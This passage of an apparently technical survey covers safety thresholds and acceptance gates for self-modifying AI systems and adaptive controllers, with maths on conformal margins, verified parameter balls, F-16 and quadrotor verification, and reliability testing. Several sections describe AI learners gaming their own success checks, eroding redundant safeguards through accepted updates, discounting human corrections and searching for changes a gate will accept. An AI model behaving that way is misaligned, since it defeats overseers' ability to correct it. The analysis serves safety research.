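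The supervisor also has to be independent of the system it supervises. In *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, Li and Lu (2026) make it a precondition for safety that the system cannot adjust its supervisor's input to pursue its own objective. In their model, a supervisory gate must distinguish as many kinds of behaviour as the system shows and act quickly enough. Once the gate falls behind, it loses effectiveness at an accelerating rate, and rebuilding it takes far more effort than maintaining it would have. The argument is theoretical. Li and Lu assume the accelerating loss, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured a deployed system with the combination of high capability and a failing gate that they warn about.

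A simulated robot experiment that Luo and colleagues describe gives an example of lost independence. In one run, the learning agent saved a program for judging whether its own attempts had succeeded. The program then marked 699 later attempts as successful and was wrong about 91% of them. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for comparable runs without the program. Three runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate how errors in judging success can carry over into what the robot learns.

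Protection can also erode one accepted update at a time. *Masked Erosion* (2026) describes how acceptance gates in self-improving agents can let redundant safeguards be lost. If two safeguards cover the same hazard, an update that deletes one can pass every behavioural test because the other still works. If a later update weakens the remaining safeguard, there is no longer a backup for that hazard.

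Small performance losses accumulate in a similar way. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, study agents that keep the same AI model but revise the software around it, such as prompts, memory and tools. If the gate that accepts or rejects updates lets each one raise the failure rate on an old task by 0.5 percentage points when it improves performance elsewhere, forty accepted updates can raise that rate by 20 points.

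Wei and colleagues derive an acceptance rule that limits the chance of ever accepting a change that makes the average result worse. The gate must test candidates on fresh tasks in every round and share one error budget among all comparisons. With at most K candidates in each of T rounds, m fresh tasks per round and an overall error probability of 5%, a candidate must reduce the measured failure rate by more than

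√(2 · ln(KT/0.05) / m)

With 1,000 tasks, the required margin is 7.7 percentage points for one candidate and 14.1 points for ten candidates a round over a hundred rounds. If the gate reuses the same tasks, the guarantee no longer applies, because the agent can adapt to them. Average performance can also improve while performance on one group of tasks gets much worse.

Tests of behaviour can also miss a learner's declining response to human correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a learner that receives both a task reward and human corrections. If it gradually gives corrections less weight, it can keep performing well while each correction changes it less, as a small synthetic study in the paper shows. Human correction is part of the backup for such a system, so the learner can weaken its backup without crossing any threshold on its behaviour.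 The paper proposes testing how strongly a batch of corrections still changes the learner, which a monitor could check alongside other quantities.

### Thresholds that follow recent errors

Engineers sometimes have no worst case they can trust, because the system changes in ways they did not foresee. A monitor can then set its margin from the errors it has recently observed. Adaptive conformal inference does this in a loop:

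1. A model predicts a safety quantity for the next step, such as the vehicle's clearance from an obstacle.
2. The monitor looks at its past prediction errors and picks a margin that only a share a of them exceeded.
3. The controller may choose only commands whose predicted clearance is at least as large as the margin.
4. After the step, the monitor checks whether the actual error exceeded the margin. If so, it counts a miss and reduces a, which widens the margin. Otherwise it raises a slightly.

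The update rule is

a_new = a + γ·(α − e)

where e is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and γ sets how fast the margin adapts. Adding up this rule over T steps gives

number of misses = α·T + (a at the start − a at the end)/γ

The last term cannot grow without limit, because once a reaches zero, the margin is as wide as it can be and misses stop. Over a long run, the miss rate therefore approaches α. If α and γ are both 0.01 and a starts at 0.01, at most 11 misses can occur in the first 1,000 steps.

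This result does not require a model of the system or depend on the system staying the same. It therefore still holds after self-modifications that would invalidate a fixed margin, provided the measurement remains accurate.

The guarantee is much weaker than preventing every violation, though. All 11 misses could come in a row. During a long quiet period the rule keeps narrowing the margin, and if the system then changes suddenly, several misses must occur before the margin is wide enough again. At ten checks a second, a long-run miss rate of 1% allows 360 misses an hour. Many would be harmless because the vehicle had spare clearance, but a single collision can be fatal. The widest margin may also leave the controller with no permitted command if the vehicle is already too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

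Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, point out that the standard rule responds the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace e with e·(1 + β·c), where c is the severity of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 9, the worst violation counts as ten ordinary misses and widens the margin accordingly. Their method limits both the frequency and average cost of violations over a long run, and in their experiments it reduced both compared with the standard rule.

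Adaptive thresholds are corrected only after a violation has occurred, so they suit violations that are individually tolerable, such as brief overheating or a small deviation from a path. For collisions, engineers still need a threshold based on the worst case.

### Why small error rates add up

Engineers rarely have a formula like the one for braking distance when an AI system rewrites its own parameters or code. They can instead use an acceptance gate to test each proposed change before it takes effect. The gate's false acceptance rate is the share of unsafe changes it lets through.

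Suppose a gate checks each change the system proposes to itself and wrongly accepts 0.1% of the unsafe ones, with independent errors. If the system proposes 1,000 unsafe changes, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 10,000, it is above 99.99%. A fixed gate will therefore almost certainly accept an unsafe change over a long enough run, even if its accuracy never declines.

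To limit the total risk, the gate has to become stricter over time. If the false acceptance rate for the nth proposal is 0.001/n², the rates add up to about 0.00164 over an unlimited number of proposals, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change stays below 0.17%.

A stricter gate for accepting updates rejects more good ones. Luo and colleagues describe a synthetic robot-learning study by Ma and Wu, who ran the same stream of candidate updates through two gates. With 2,000 test episodes per stage, the more conservative gate accepted none of the updates and the other accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, the robot learned better when it adopted every update than when it used either gate.

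Scrivens turns this conflict into a mathematical question. Let δₙ be the false acceptance rate at step n, and tₙ the share of safe changes that the gate accepts. A gate for lasting self-improvement should satisfy two conditions:

- The sum of all δₙ is finite, so the total risk stays bounded.
- The sum of all tₙ is infinite, so useful changes never dry up.

### The limit on useful changes

Scrivens considers a gate that measures a set of features of each proposed change and accepts the change if those features fall in some region A. He assumes that unsafe changes also occur in every region of feature values where safe changes occur.

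Let R be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable a given feature value is for a safe change than for an unsafe one. The share of safe changes in A is then the average of R over all unsafe changes, counting only those in A:

t = E[R · 1_A]

Here 1_A is 1 inside A and 0 outside. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives for any number s > 1

t ≤ C · δ^β, where β = 1 − 1/s and C = (E[R^s])^(1/s)

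A gate that admits few unsafe changes must have a small acceptance region. That region can contain many safe changes only if R is very large there, and C measures how far this is possible.

To complete the proof, suppose δₙ falls as 1/n^p with p greater than 1, which keeps the total risk finite. Then tₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^(pβ). If pβ is also greater than 1, the sum of the tₙ is finite, so useful changes eventually stop. This always holds for large enough s, provided the average of R^s exists. For example, with p = 2 and s = 3, β is 2/3 and tₙ must fall at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3).

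Scrivens calculates the best result any such gate can achieve over a limited number of steps. Suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for unsafe changes and 1 for safe ones. Over a million steps with a total risk budget of 1, the best policy is to divide the budget evenly across the steps, which allows a false acceptance rate of one in a million per step. The gate must then reject every score below 4.75. A safe change scores higher than that with a probability of 0.000087, so even if all million proposed changes are safe, the gate accepts only about 87 of them.

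A budget of 1 is not even strict. If every proposal were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average, and the chance of accepting at least one would again be 63%. Reducing this chance to 1% requires a budget of about 0.01, which would let the gate accept only about two safe changes in a million.

The separation matters even more than the budget:

| Separation between safe and unsafe scores | Most safe changes accepted in a million steps, with a budget of 1 |
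|---|---|
| 0.09 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 226,000 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, measured separations of 0.06 to 0.09 for the controllers of three simulated robots. A gate that relied on features with so little separation would be almost useless over a million steps, but a test with a separation of 5 would do well.

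### A verified ball around a safe setting

Scrivens's alternative starts from a parameter setting that engineers have already checked. Call the setting θ₀, and let m be its margin, for example the smallest distance between a robot and any obstacle across a fixed list of test journeys. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the robot's path can change per unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts a new setting only if its distance from θ₀ is less than

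r = m/L

Inside this ball the path changes by less than m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle on any of the test journeys. If m and L are correct, the false acceptance rate is zero. The disk margin uses similar reasoning.

In the companion paper, Scrivens applied this to a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot past three obstacles. The margin was 0.326 and the estimated L was 44.6, giving a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 small random changes in the test, with no false acceptances. Each check took 0.01 ms, compared with 410 ms for simulating the journeys.

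However, the ball is very small. Scrivens tested the competing gates with random changes whose typical length was 0.155, or 21 times the ball's radius, and the ball would accept practically none of those. He tested the ball with changes about thirty times smaller, so the comparison does not show that it handles the same changes better than the competing gates.

To move further, the system can fully recheck a new setting and centre another ball on it, which Scrivens calls ball chaining. In a simulation, a robot arm's performance improved over ten successive balls, and its safety margin roughly doubled. When he added obstacles to the workspace, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 in a representative run, because the optimiser kept moving towards the edge of the safe region. In one of five such runs, 6 of 400 checks were false acceptances. A correct ball cannot produce any, so the estimated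 margin or Lipschitz constant must have been wrong, even though Scrivens had multiplied his measured L by a conservatism factor of 2.5.

### Tests on language models

Scrivens also tried the ball on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. He fine-tuned it by training 147,456 additional parameters and judged safety by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity after fine-tuning was 16.3, and he set the limit at twice that, 32.6, which left a margin of about 16.3. He estimated L from random changes and multiplied the estimate by 5, which gave 0.168.

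These figures give m/L = 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector θ₀. All 50 random changes he tried within that radius were safe, and none raised the perplexity by more than about 0.05. Of 100 changes outside it, 8 were unsafe, all more than 3.8 (1.5 times the radius) from θ₀. If any of those 8 lay within 97 of θ₀, the estimate of L was too low, and the formula would have accepted an unsafe change without the cap. The experiment therefore supports the capped radius but does not test the formula m/L.

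In a larger experiment, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (7.6 billion parameters) for 200 steps. The model counted as safe if it responded acceptably to every prompt in an adversarial set. With ten prompts, the ball accepted 158 steps without a full check, the other 42 passed the check, and the final model was safe. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the ball accepted 151 steps, and 20 of the other 49 failed the check. The final model failed one prompt, so it counted as unsafe.

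Scrivens concludes that the method works with any definition of safety, because the ball's acceptance rate hardly changed. But the rate could have stayed the same because acceptance depends only on distance, not on the model's answers. If the gate had been sound and the run had kept only accepted changes, the final model would have passed. The margin in these runs also appears to be the share of prompts that the model passes. That share changes in jumps, one prompt at a time, so no finite L can limit how quickly it changes.

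### Assessing the limit and the alternative

The proof of the bound is correct, but the bound applies to fewer gates than the contrast between "classification" and "verification" suggests. The ball also sorts changes into accepted and rejected, but the bound doesn't apply to it because it identifies a region of parameter settings that only safe changes can reach, which violates the overlap assumption. If a full parameter setting determines whether the system is safe, no setting can be both safe and unsafe. Overlap appears when a gate reduces the setting to a few features that are the same for some safe and unsafe settings.

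A gate can therefore do better by collecting more information. In the companion experiments, Scrivens compared the ball with three gates based on methods from safe reinforcement learning. All three accepted unsafe changes when they had only partial simulations, but two of them accepted none when they had access to the full safety check. Such checks take a lot of computation, which is a separate obstacle from the mathematical limit.

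Scrivens also reports that eighteen trained gates failed the two conditions. These failures provide little evidence about the theorem, because any gate with a constant false acceptance rate above zero fails automatically. Its false acceptance rates add up to infinity, and no finite experiment can measure an infinite sum. In one synthetic test with a separation of 2, the best gate accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it failed for this reason. The experiments do show that many of the gates were poor. One neural network classified its training examples perfectly, yet over 200 later steps its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its true acceptance rates to only 66.

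The theorem is also limited to risks that fall as 1/n^p with p above 1. If δₙ instead falls as 1/(n·(ln n)²), the total risk is still finite, but the limit on useful changes falls so slowly that its sum is infinite. Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may then satisfy both conditions. It does so for normally distributed scores, so the claim that no classifier can is too broad. This exception makes little practical difference, because no schedule with the same total risk budget can allow more than 87 changes in a million steps at a separation of 1.

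Scrivens compares these 87 changes with 500,000 for the ball. He assumes a 50% acceptance rate over a million proposals. In the GPT-2 test the acceptance rate was 35%, and on the 240-parameter controller it ranged from almost zero to 100%, depending on the size of the changes. He also counts every accepted change as equally useful. However many changes are accepted within one ball, the system stays within a distance r of where it started. Going further requires new balls, each with its own full safety check.

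The most serious practical gap is the Lipschitz constant. For small networks of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculates it analytically, which makes the guarantee as strong as the model of the robot and the list of journeys. These proven limits are much larger than the estimates, so they give much smaller balls. For the largest of these networks, the radius was 0.00003, compared with 0.024 from the estimate. For language models he relies on estimates, and an estimate from random directions can miss a direction in which behaviour changes much faster. Scrivens did not test changes chosen by an adversary. A system that searches for changes its gate will accept could find such a direction, and it could also raise a trained gate's false acceptance rate well above the rate engineers measured on random proposals.

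Scrivens's distinction has begun to circulate among people who build AI evaluations. In the blog essay *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, harryfloyd adopts it without testing the mathematics and describes a verifier as something that produces a record others can replay and check. This requirement is weaker than Scrivens's, because a gate can produce a replayable record and still accept unsafe changes, although the record makes mistakes easier to find.

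Both of Scrivens's results also take the definition of "safe" as given. The robot's ball is defined for a fixed list of journeys, so it does not cover journeys that become possible only after the robot improves. The GPT-2 ball would accept a model that had learned to give dangerous advice, as long as it still predicted ordinary text well. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the theory of computation to prove a similar limit. When the system's behaviour has no bound, any fixed gate that accepts changes by checking proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. If engineers restrict the evaluation to a finite set of tests, exhaustive checking becomes reliable for those tests. The remaining risk is the gap between the tests and what the engineers wanted, which a self-modification can widen while still passing every test.

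## Testing a threshold with simulation, worst-case search and proof

Engineers can test a threshold on a model of the system before relying on it. In Monte Carlo simulation, they run the model many times under randomly drawn conditions to estimate how often the threshold fails. In a worst-case search, they look for one set of conditions that makes it fail. A formal proof shows that it cannot fail under any conditions in a stated range. A threshold can pass one of these tests and fail another.

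### The braking threshold under all three tests

The vehicle from earlier approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s. Its engineers allow for brakes up to 10% weaker than expected, a reaction up to 0.1 s slower, a speed up to 2% higher and a distance reading up to 1 m too long. Treating these errors as independent gave a threshold of 43.9 m, and adding them directly gave 47.5 m.

For the Monte Carlo test, suppose each error is normally distributed and its limit is two standard deviations from the expected value. The search and the proof cover only errors within the limits.

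| Threshold | Random runs that end in a collision | Worst case within the limits | Proof within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.9 m | 2.3% | Collision at 6.4 m/s | Impossible |
| 47.5 m | 0.03% | Collision at 1.4 m/s | Impossible |
| 47.7 m | 0.03% | Stops in time | Holds |

The 47.5 m threshold fails the search because the errors reinforce one another. Weak brakes add more to the stopping distance at a higher speed, so the four errors together require 47.7 m, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. Random runs would almost never reveal this failure, because all four errors reach their limits together less than once in three million runs.

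The proof for 47.7 m is that each error can only lengthen the stopping distance, so the worst case has all four errors at their limits. At this threshold, 0.03% of the random runs still end in a collision, because normally distributed errors sometimes exceed the proof's limits of two standard deviations. The proof does not cover brakes that are 25% too weak.

Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that a worst-case design can be more dangerous than a probabilistic one. Some problems have a worst-case solution only if the designer leaves out cases that could occur, and the risk from those cases can exceed the risk that a probabilistic design accepts openly. However, the probabilistic figure of 0.03% also depends on an assumption, and it is too low if very weak brakes are more common than a normal distribution implies.

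A self-modification can invalidate all three tests at once, for example if the controller learns to approach at 25 m/s.

### Rare failures

If a threshold fails with probability p, the estimate of p from N random runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) derives from this that the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows as 1/p. Estimating the vehicle's 0.03% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 300,000 runs. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability equally well takes 100 million runs, or more than three years at one second per run. Simulating a whole rocket flight takes longer than a second, and *Measures and LMI for space launcher robust control validation* (Henrion, Ganet-Schoeller and Bennani, 2012) mentions simulation time as a difficulty for Monte Carlo testing of launchers.

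Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes its use for systems that keep aircraft apart. Engineers simulate more of the encounters that are likely to end in a near-collision, then reduce the weight of each result in proportion to how much they over-represented it. For the vehicle, they could mostly simulate weak brakes. The method works well only with a good sampling distribution, and choosing one requires some idea of where the failures are. That is harder to know for an adaptive controller, because its failure may follow a long period of small signals, like the sensor noise that slowly raised the tank's gain.

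### Searching for one failure

A worst-case search needs a number that shows how close each simulated run came to failing. If a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, that number is 120 minus its top speed in that time, and the search looks for a run where it is negative. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example in which full throttle for only the first part of the run produces a top speed of 119.6, a near miss, while full throttle throughout produces 120.2 and violates the requirement.

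They had a language model, GPT-5 mini, choose each input after reading the requirement, the names of the signals and the results of earlier runs. They compared it with random sampling and with the best conventional tools, including FReaK, which learns a simplified linear model of the system and searches that. Each method had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, or 100 for the language model. These are four of the 21 requirements, with the average number of simulations in the successful attempts:

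| System | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed limit | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (4.8) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (1.0) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| Neural network controller | 10 of 10 (38.6) | 10 of 10 (2.0) | 1 of 10 (97) |
| Steam condenser | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (45.1) | 0 of 10 |

Random sampling never found the failure on the F-16 benchmark, but both guided methods found it on their first simulation. The benchmark is a public software model, so this is not evidence of a fault in the system on real F-16s. On the steam condenser, the language model found no failure in ten attempts, although one existed, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. The language model's smaller budget may explain some of that result, since FReaK needed 45 simulations on average.

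Engineers can also search through kinds of damage instead of inputs, as in the parametric safety margin, but the result depends heavily on what the search includes. *An Adaptive Control Technology for Flight Safety* (Matsutani, 2010) compares an adaptive controller with a fixed one. In one simulation, the elevators lost 30% of their effectiveness and the ailerons and rudders 10%, the centre of gravity shifted, and the aircraft started with a slightly wrong angle of attack. The adaptive controller followed its commands well, but the aircraft became unstable with the fixed controller. When the only fault was a 0.74 s delay in the control signals, the fixed controller met every requirement and the adaptive one did not. A search limited to damaged control surfaces would have missed this weakness.

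### An adaptive F-16 controller

Simulation and proof can give very different numbers for the same adaptive controller. In *Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation*, Wagner, Henrion and Hromčík (2020) applied both to a model of an F-16's pitching motion. A fixed baseline controller kept the aircraft at a commanded angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. They tested this controller alone and with a model reference adaptive controller added.

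The aircraft's initial angle of attack could be anywhere from −10 to 10 degrees, and its initial pitch rate anywhere from −10 to 10 degrees per second. A controller passed if the squared error in angle of attack at the end of the run was at most 0.003 square radians, which corresponds to an error of at most 3.1 degrees.

The proof calculates an upper limit on the final error without simulating individual flights:

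1. It describes all possible flights together by how much time they spend in each region of states. This description is called an occupation measure.
2. The aircraft's equations of motion become linear constraints on the occupation measure.
3. A solver finds the largest final error that satisfies the constraints.

A computer cannot handle the full set of constraints, so the solver uses a finite number of them, set by the relaxation order. With too few constraints, the solver also admits motions that no real trajectory could produce, which makes the calculated error too large but never too small. Raising the order adds constraints, so this upper bound on the error can only stay the same or fall.

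For comparison, Wagner and colleagues simulated flights from a grid of evenly spaced starting conditions. They call this Monte Carlo, but a fixed grid cannot give a failure probability. The results, with the certified bounds at order 5, were:

| Flight condition | Controller | Largest simulated error | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | Baseline | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Normal flight | Adaptive | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
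| Elevator at 40% effectiveness, with a disturbance | Baseline | 0.0015 | 0.0036 |
| Elevator at 40% effectiveness, with a disturbance | Adaptive | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0007 |
| Elevator at 40% effectiveness, with sideslip and a 5° command | Baseline | Some flights diverge | 0.190 |
| Elevator at 40% effectiveness, with sideslip and a 5° command | Adaptive | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00298 |

(The paper's wording assigns the simulated values in the first two conditions the other way round. The order here is the one that agrees with the certified bounds in the second condition.)

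In normal flight, both controllers pass easily. But the baseline's simulated error is above its certified upper bound, which is impossible if both numbers are exact and on the same scale. Either the solver or the simulation has a small numerical error, or the paper gives the simulated error without squaring it.

In the second condition, the baseline controller passes every simulation but never gets a certificate. Its bound falls only from 0.0041 to 0.0036 between orders 3 and 5. The controller may still meet the limit, but this has not been proved.

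In the third condition, the baseline controller does fail. Flights that start with certain combinations of large angle of attack and large pitch rate diverge, while others settle. A sparse set of simulations could miss the combinations that cause divergence. If they made up 1% of the starting range, for example, 100 random starts would miss all of them 37% of the time.

The adaptive controller settles from every simulated start, but certifying it takes far more work:

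| Relaxation order | Certified bound | Equivalent error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.373 | 35° | 8 s |
| 2 | 0.214 | 26.5° | 107 s |
| 3 | 0.191 | 25° | 924 s |
| 4 | 0.0259 | 9.2° | 10,500 s |
| 5 | 0.00298 | 3.1° | 53,900 s |

The order-1 bound of 35 degrees contains no information about the controller. The calculation allows angles of attack from −30 to 30 degrees, and 35 degrees is the distance from the 5-degree command to the far end of that range. The bound meets the 0.003 limit only at order 5, after 15 hours of computing. The paper's text gives order 4, but in its table the order-4 bound is almost nine times the limit.

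The final error was less than a hundred-thousandth of a degree in simulation, but the proof guarantees only that it is within 3.1 degrees. If the requirement had been 1 degree, the controller would have met it in every simulation and still failed certification at order 5. A threshold derived from the proof would have to allow for an error much larger than any seen in simulation, but the proof also covers the starting conditions between the grid points.

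The certificate also covers only runs that start with the adaptive parameter at zero and end after 30 seconds, not a controller whose parameter has drifted for an hour. The calculation includes only flights that stay within the allowed range throughout, so a separate argument has to rule out flights that leave it early. Wagner and colleagues also reduced the controller to one adaptive parameter and replaced an absolute value in the update law with a square, which reduced the number of constraints in the calculation. The certificate applies to that simplified law.

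The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger models. This model has four variables besides time, and at order 5 each occupation measure requires 3,003 numbers. For an aircraft model with twelve variables, each would require more than 1.1 million.

### A quadrotor with delayed commands

Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of L1 Adaptive Control using Verse Library*, checked a larger system, a quadrotor with 18 variables, by accepting a weaker guarantee. They used reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing every state the system can reach. If this region contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for the period analysed.

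The Verse tool works from a simulator, so it does not need the controller's equations. It estimates from sample runs how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, then widens a simulated trajectory into a tube that should contain the others. Because the separation rate is estimated from samples, the guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the estimate holds for all but a small share of trajectories.

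Song and colleagues tested a drone whose mass differed from the value its controller assumed and changed during flight within known limits. Adding L1 adaptive control to the baseline controller made height tracking better and more consistent. They then delayed the control signals. They judged performance reasonably good with delays up to 60 ms, and it worsened gradually as the delay increased. The longest delay they show is 120 ms.

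The 60 ms figure is a judgement about tracking, not a delay margin, which is the delay at which instability begins. The study is a short report on work in progress and sets no numerical limit on the tracking error. To set a runtime threshold for delay, an engineer would first have to choose such a limit and then find the longest delay at which the whole tube stays within it.

### What current tools can verify

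The strongest recent tools verify neural network controllers that no longer change. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves stability for a system's exact nonlinear equations. Its program trains a second neural network to act as the energy-like function in a Lyapunov proof. It then divides the range of states into regions where that network is linear and checks each one. If a region fails, the program uses an example from it for further training.

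*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies reachability analysis to twelve standard problems with 2 to 12 variables. Its tool produced a result for ten of them, more than any of the five competing tools tested. It certified six of the eight systems that meet their requirements and calculated reachable sets for the four that do not.

| System | Variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
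| Inverted pendulum, neural controller | 2 | Yarbrough and colleagues proved it stable in 11 s |
| Two-link robot arm, neural controller | 4 | Yarbrough and colleagues proved it stable in 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model, no neural controller | 10 | Yarbrough and colleagues proved it stable in 77 s |
| Attitude control, neural controller | 6 | Akinwande and colleagues certified it in 3.5 s |
| Spacecraft docking, neural controller | 4 | Inconclusive with every tool that supports it |
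| Quadrotor, neural controller | 12 | Inconclusive with every tool that supports it |

The number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. No tool could solve the four-variable docking problem, while the ten-variable epidemic model took just over a minute. The tools calculate a region larger than the one the system can reach, so an inconclusive result does not mean that the system is unsafe.

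Still, the difficulty generally rises fast with size. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking their kind of Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also says that verification can become intractable as the number of variables grows. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), even a search for counterexamples, which takes much less computation than a proof, did not succeed on the hardest twelve-variable system.

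A controller that keeps learning is harder to prove safe, because either its parameters become extra variables, as in the F-16 study, or engineers have to repeat the proof after every update. The proof for the robot arm took 53 minutes, which is far too long for a controller that updates every second.

One way round this is to verify in advance everything the controller may become. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) lets a learning algorithm choose only from a finite library of gain settings. The tracking error z has 14 components, and setting i gives the error dynamics a matrix Aᵢ. Every setting must satisfy

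AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q

for the same positive definite matrices P and Q. The quantity zᵀPz then acts as a shared energy function. Apart from the effect of the commanded path, it decreases under every setting, so switching between them cannot cause the kind of divergence seen in the Markus-Yamabe example. The learner gives up any setting outside the library, much as Scrivens's gate gives up changes outside its verified ball. The certificate covers limits on tracking error only, so other physical limits need separate checks.

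Another way is to check a safety certificate during operation, and only for the region the system is predicted to enter next, as *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does. This avoids checking the whole range of states in advance, but a failed check is useful only if a backup controller can still act in time.

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) use a controller that learns in flight about disturbances such as wind or a new payload. The safety margin is wide while the controller's estimate of the disturbance is uncertain, and narrows as data come in. The safety guarantee holds with a stated probability, and only if the disturbance changes smoothly enough.

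### What the model leaves out

Random simulation, worst-case search and proof all test a model of the system. For example, a stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a two-dimensional quadrotor with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof of stability for this benchmark applies to the approximation, and extending it to the quadrotor requires a bound on the difference between the two.

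Even with exact equations, the proof may cover only some of the system's possible states. *SOS-based Stability Verification for Saturated INDI Control of Hybrid-VTOL Aircraft* (2026) certifies an aircraft's pitch-rate controller within a predefined region. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) exclude a small area around the target state, where the calculation is numerically difficult. They note that they therefore do not prove that the system settles exactly on the target.

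The F-16 certificate leaves out actuator dynamics, so the elevator in the model responds instantly. Wagner and colleagues name actuator dynamics as a subject for future work. Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers are sensitive to this kind of omission. Raising the relaxation order would not reveal the problem, because every bound would still assume an elevator that responds instantly.

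If engineers know what behaviour the model is missing, they can add it, as Song and colleagues did with delay. Otherwise, they need a margin on top of the verified limit, or tests on the real hardware, like the flight tests that exposed the error in Mansur and colleagues' helicopter model.

The proof for the braking vehicle has the same weakness. It assumes that the brakes reach full strength immediately after the reaction time. If the brakes do nothing for another 0.2 s while pressure builds in the brake lines, the vehicle can hit the obstacle at 6.6 m/s even with the threshold of 47.7 m from the proof. Engineers could measure this lag in a braking test on the real vehicle and repeat the proof with it included, which gives a threshold of 51.8 m.

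## Operating evidence and approval of systems that change

Tests on the real vehicle do not depend on a model, but a short run of successful tests provides little evidence about rare failures. Even a long run can become irrelevant if the system changes.

### The rule of three

Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run has only a 5% chance:

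e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If a vehicle makes 300 emergency stops without a collision, engineers can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that its threshold fails in at most 1% of such stops.

In the random simulations, the 47.7 m threshold failed in 0.03% of stops. Showing that the real rate is no higher would take 10,000 stops without a collision, or about 15,800 if one of them ended in a collision. A system is likely to pass such a test only if its real rate is well below 0.03%, because at exactly 0.03% the chance of 10,000 stops without a collision is only 5%. The tests also have to resemble actual use, since 10,000 stops on a dry road are weak evidence about stops on a wet one.

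The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aviation authorities commonly ask that a catastrophic failure be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that by testing takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate those hours.

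In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot establish that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. They did not argue that software can never be that reliable. They also rejected two ways around the problem. One is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, and extrapolate it. Checking the extrapolation at such a low rate would require the same impossible test.

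The other is to run several independently written programs side by side. If two controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just one failure in a thousand affects both, they fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Testing to rule out that small overlap would again take billions of hours. The same objection applies to a controller and its backup if they share a sensor, a power supply or a mistaken assumption.

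### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test record shows. They may have proved parts of it correct, or built it by a method that has worked well before. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally needs a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which is hard to justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed, requires engineers to state only one or two beliefs that they can defend. The calculation then assumes the least favourable prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

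Suppose they have confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and they want to show that it is below a higher limit b. The least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, since testing has most trouble telling those two rates apart. After T hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

confidence that the rate is below b = θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT))

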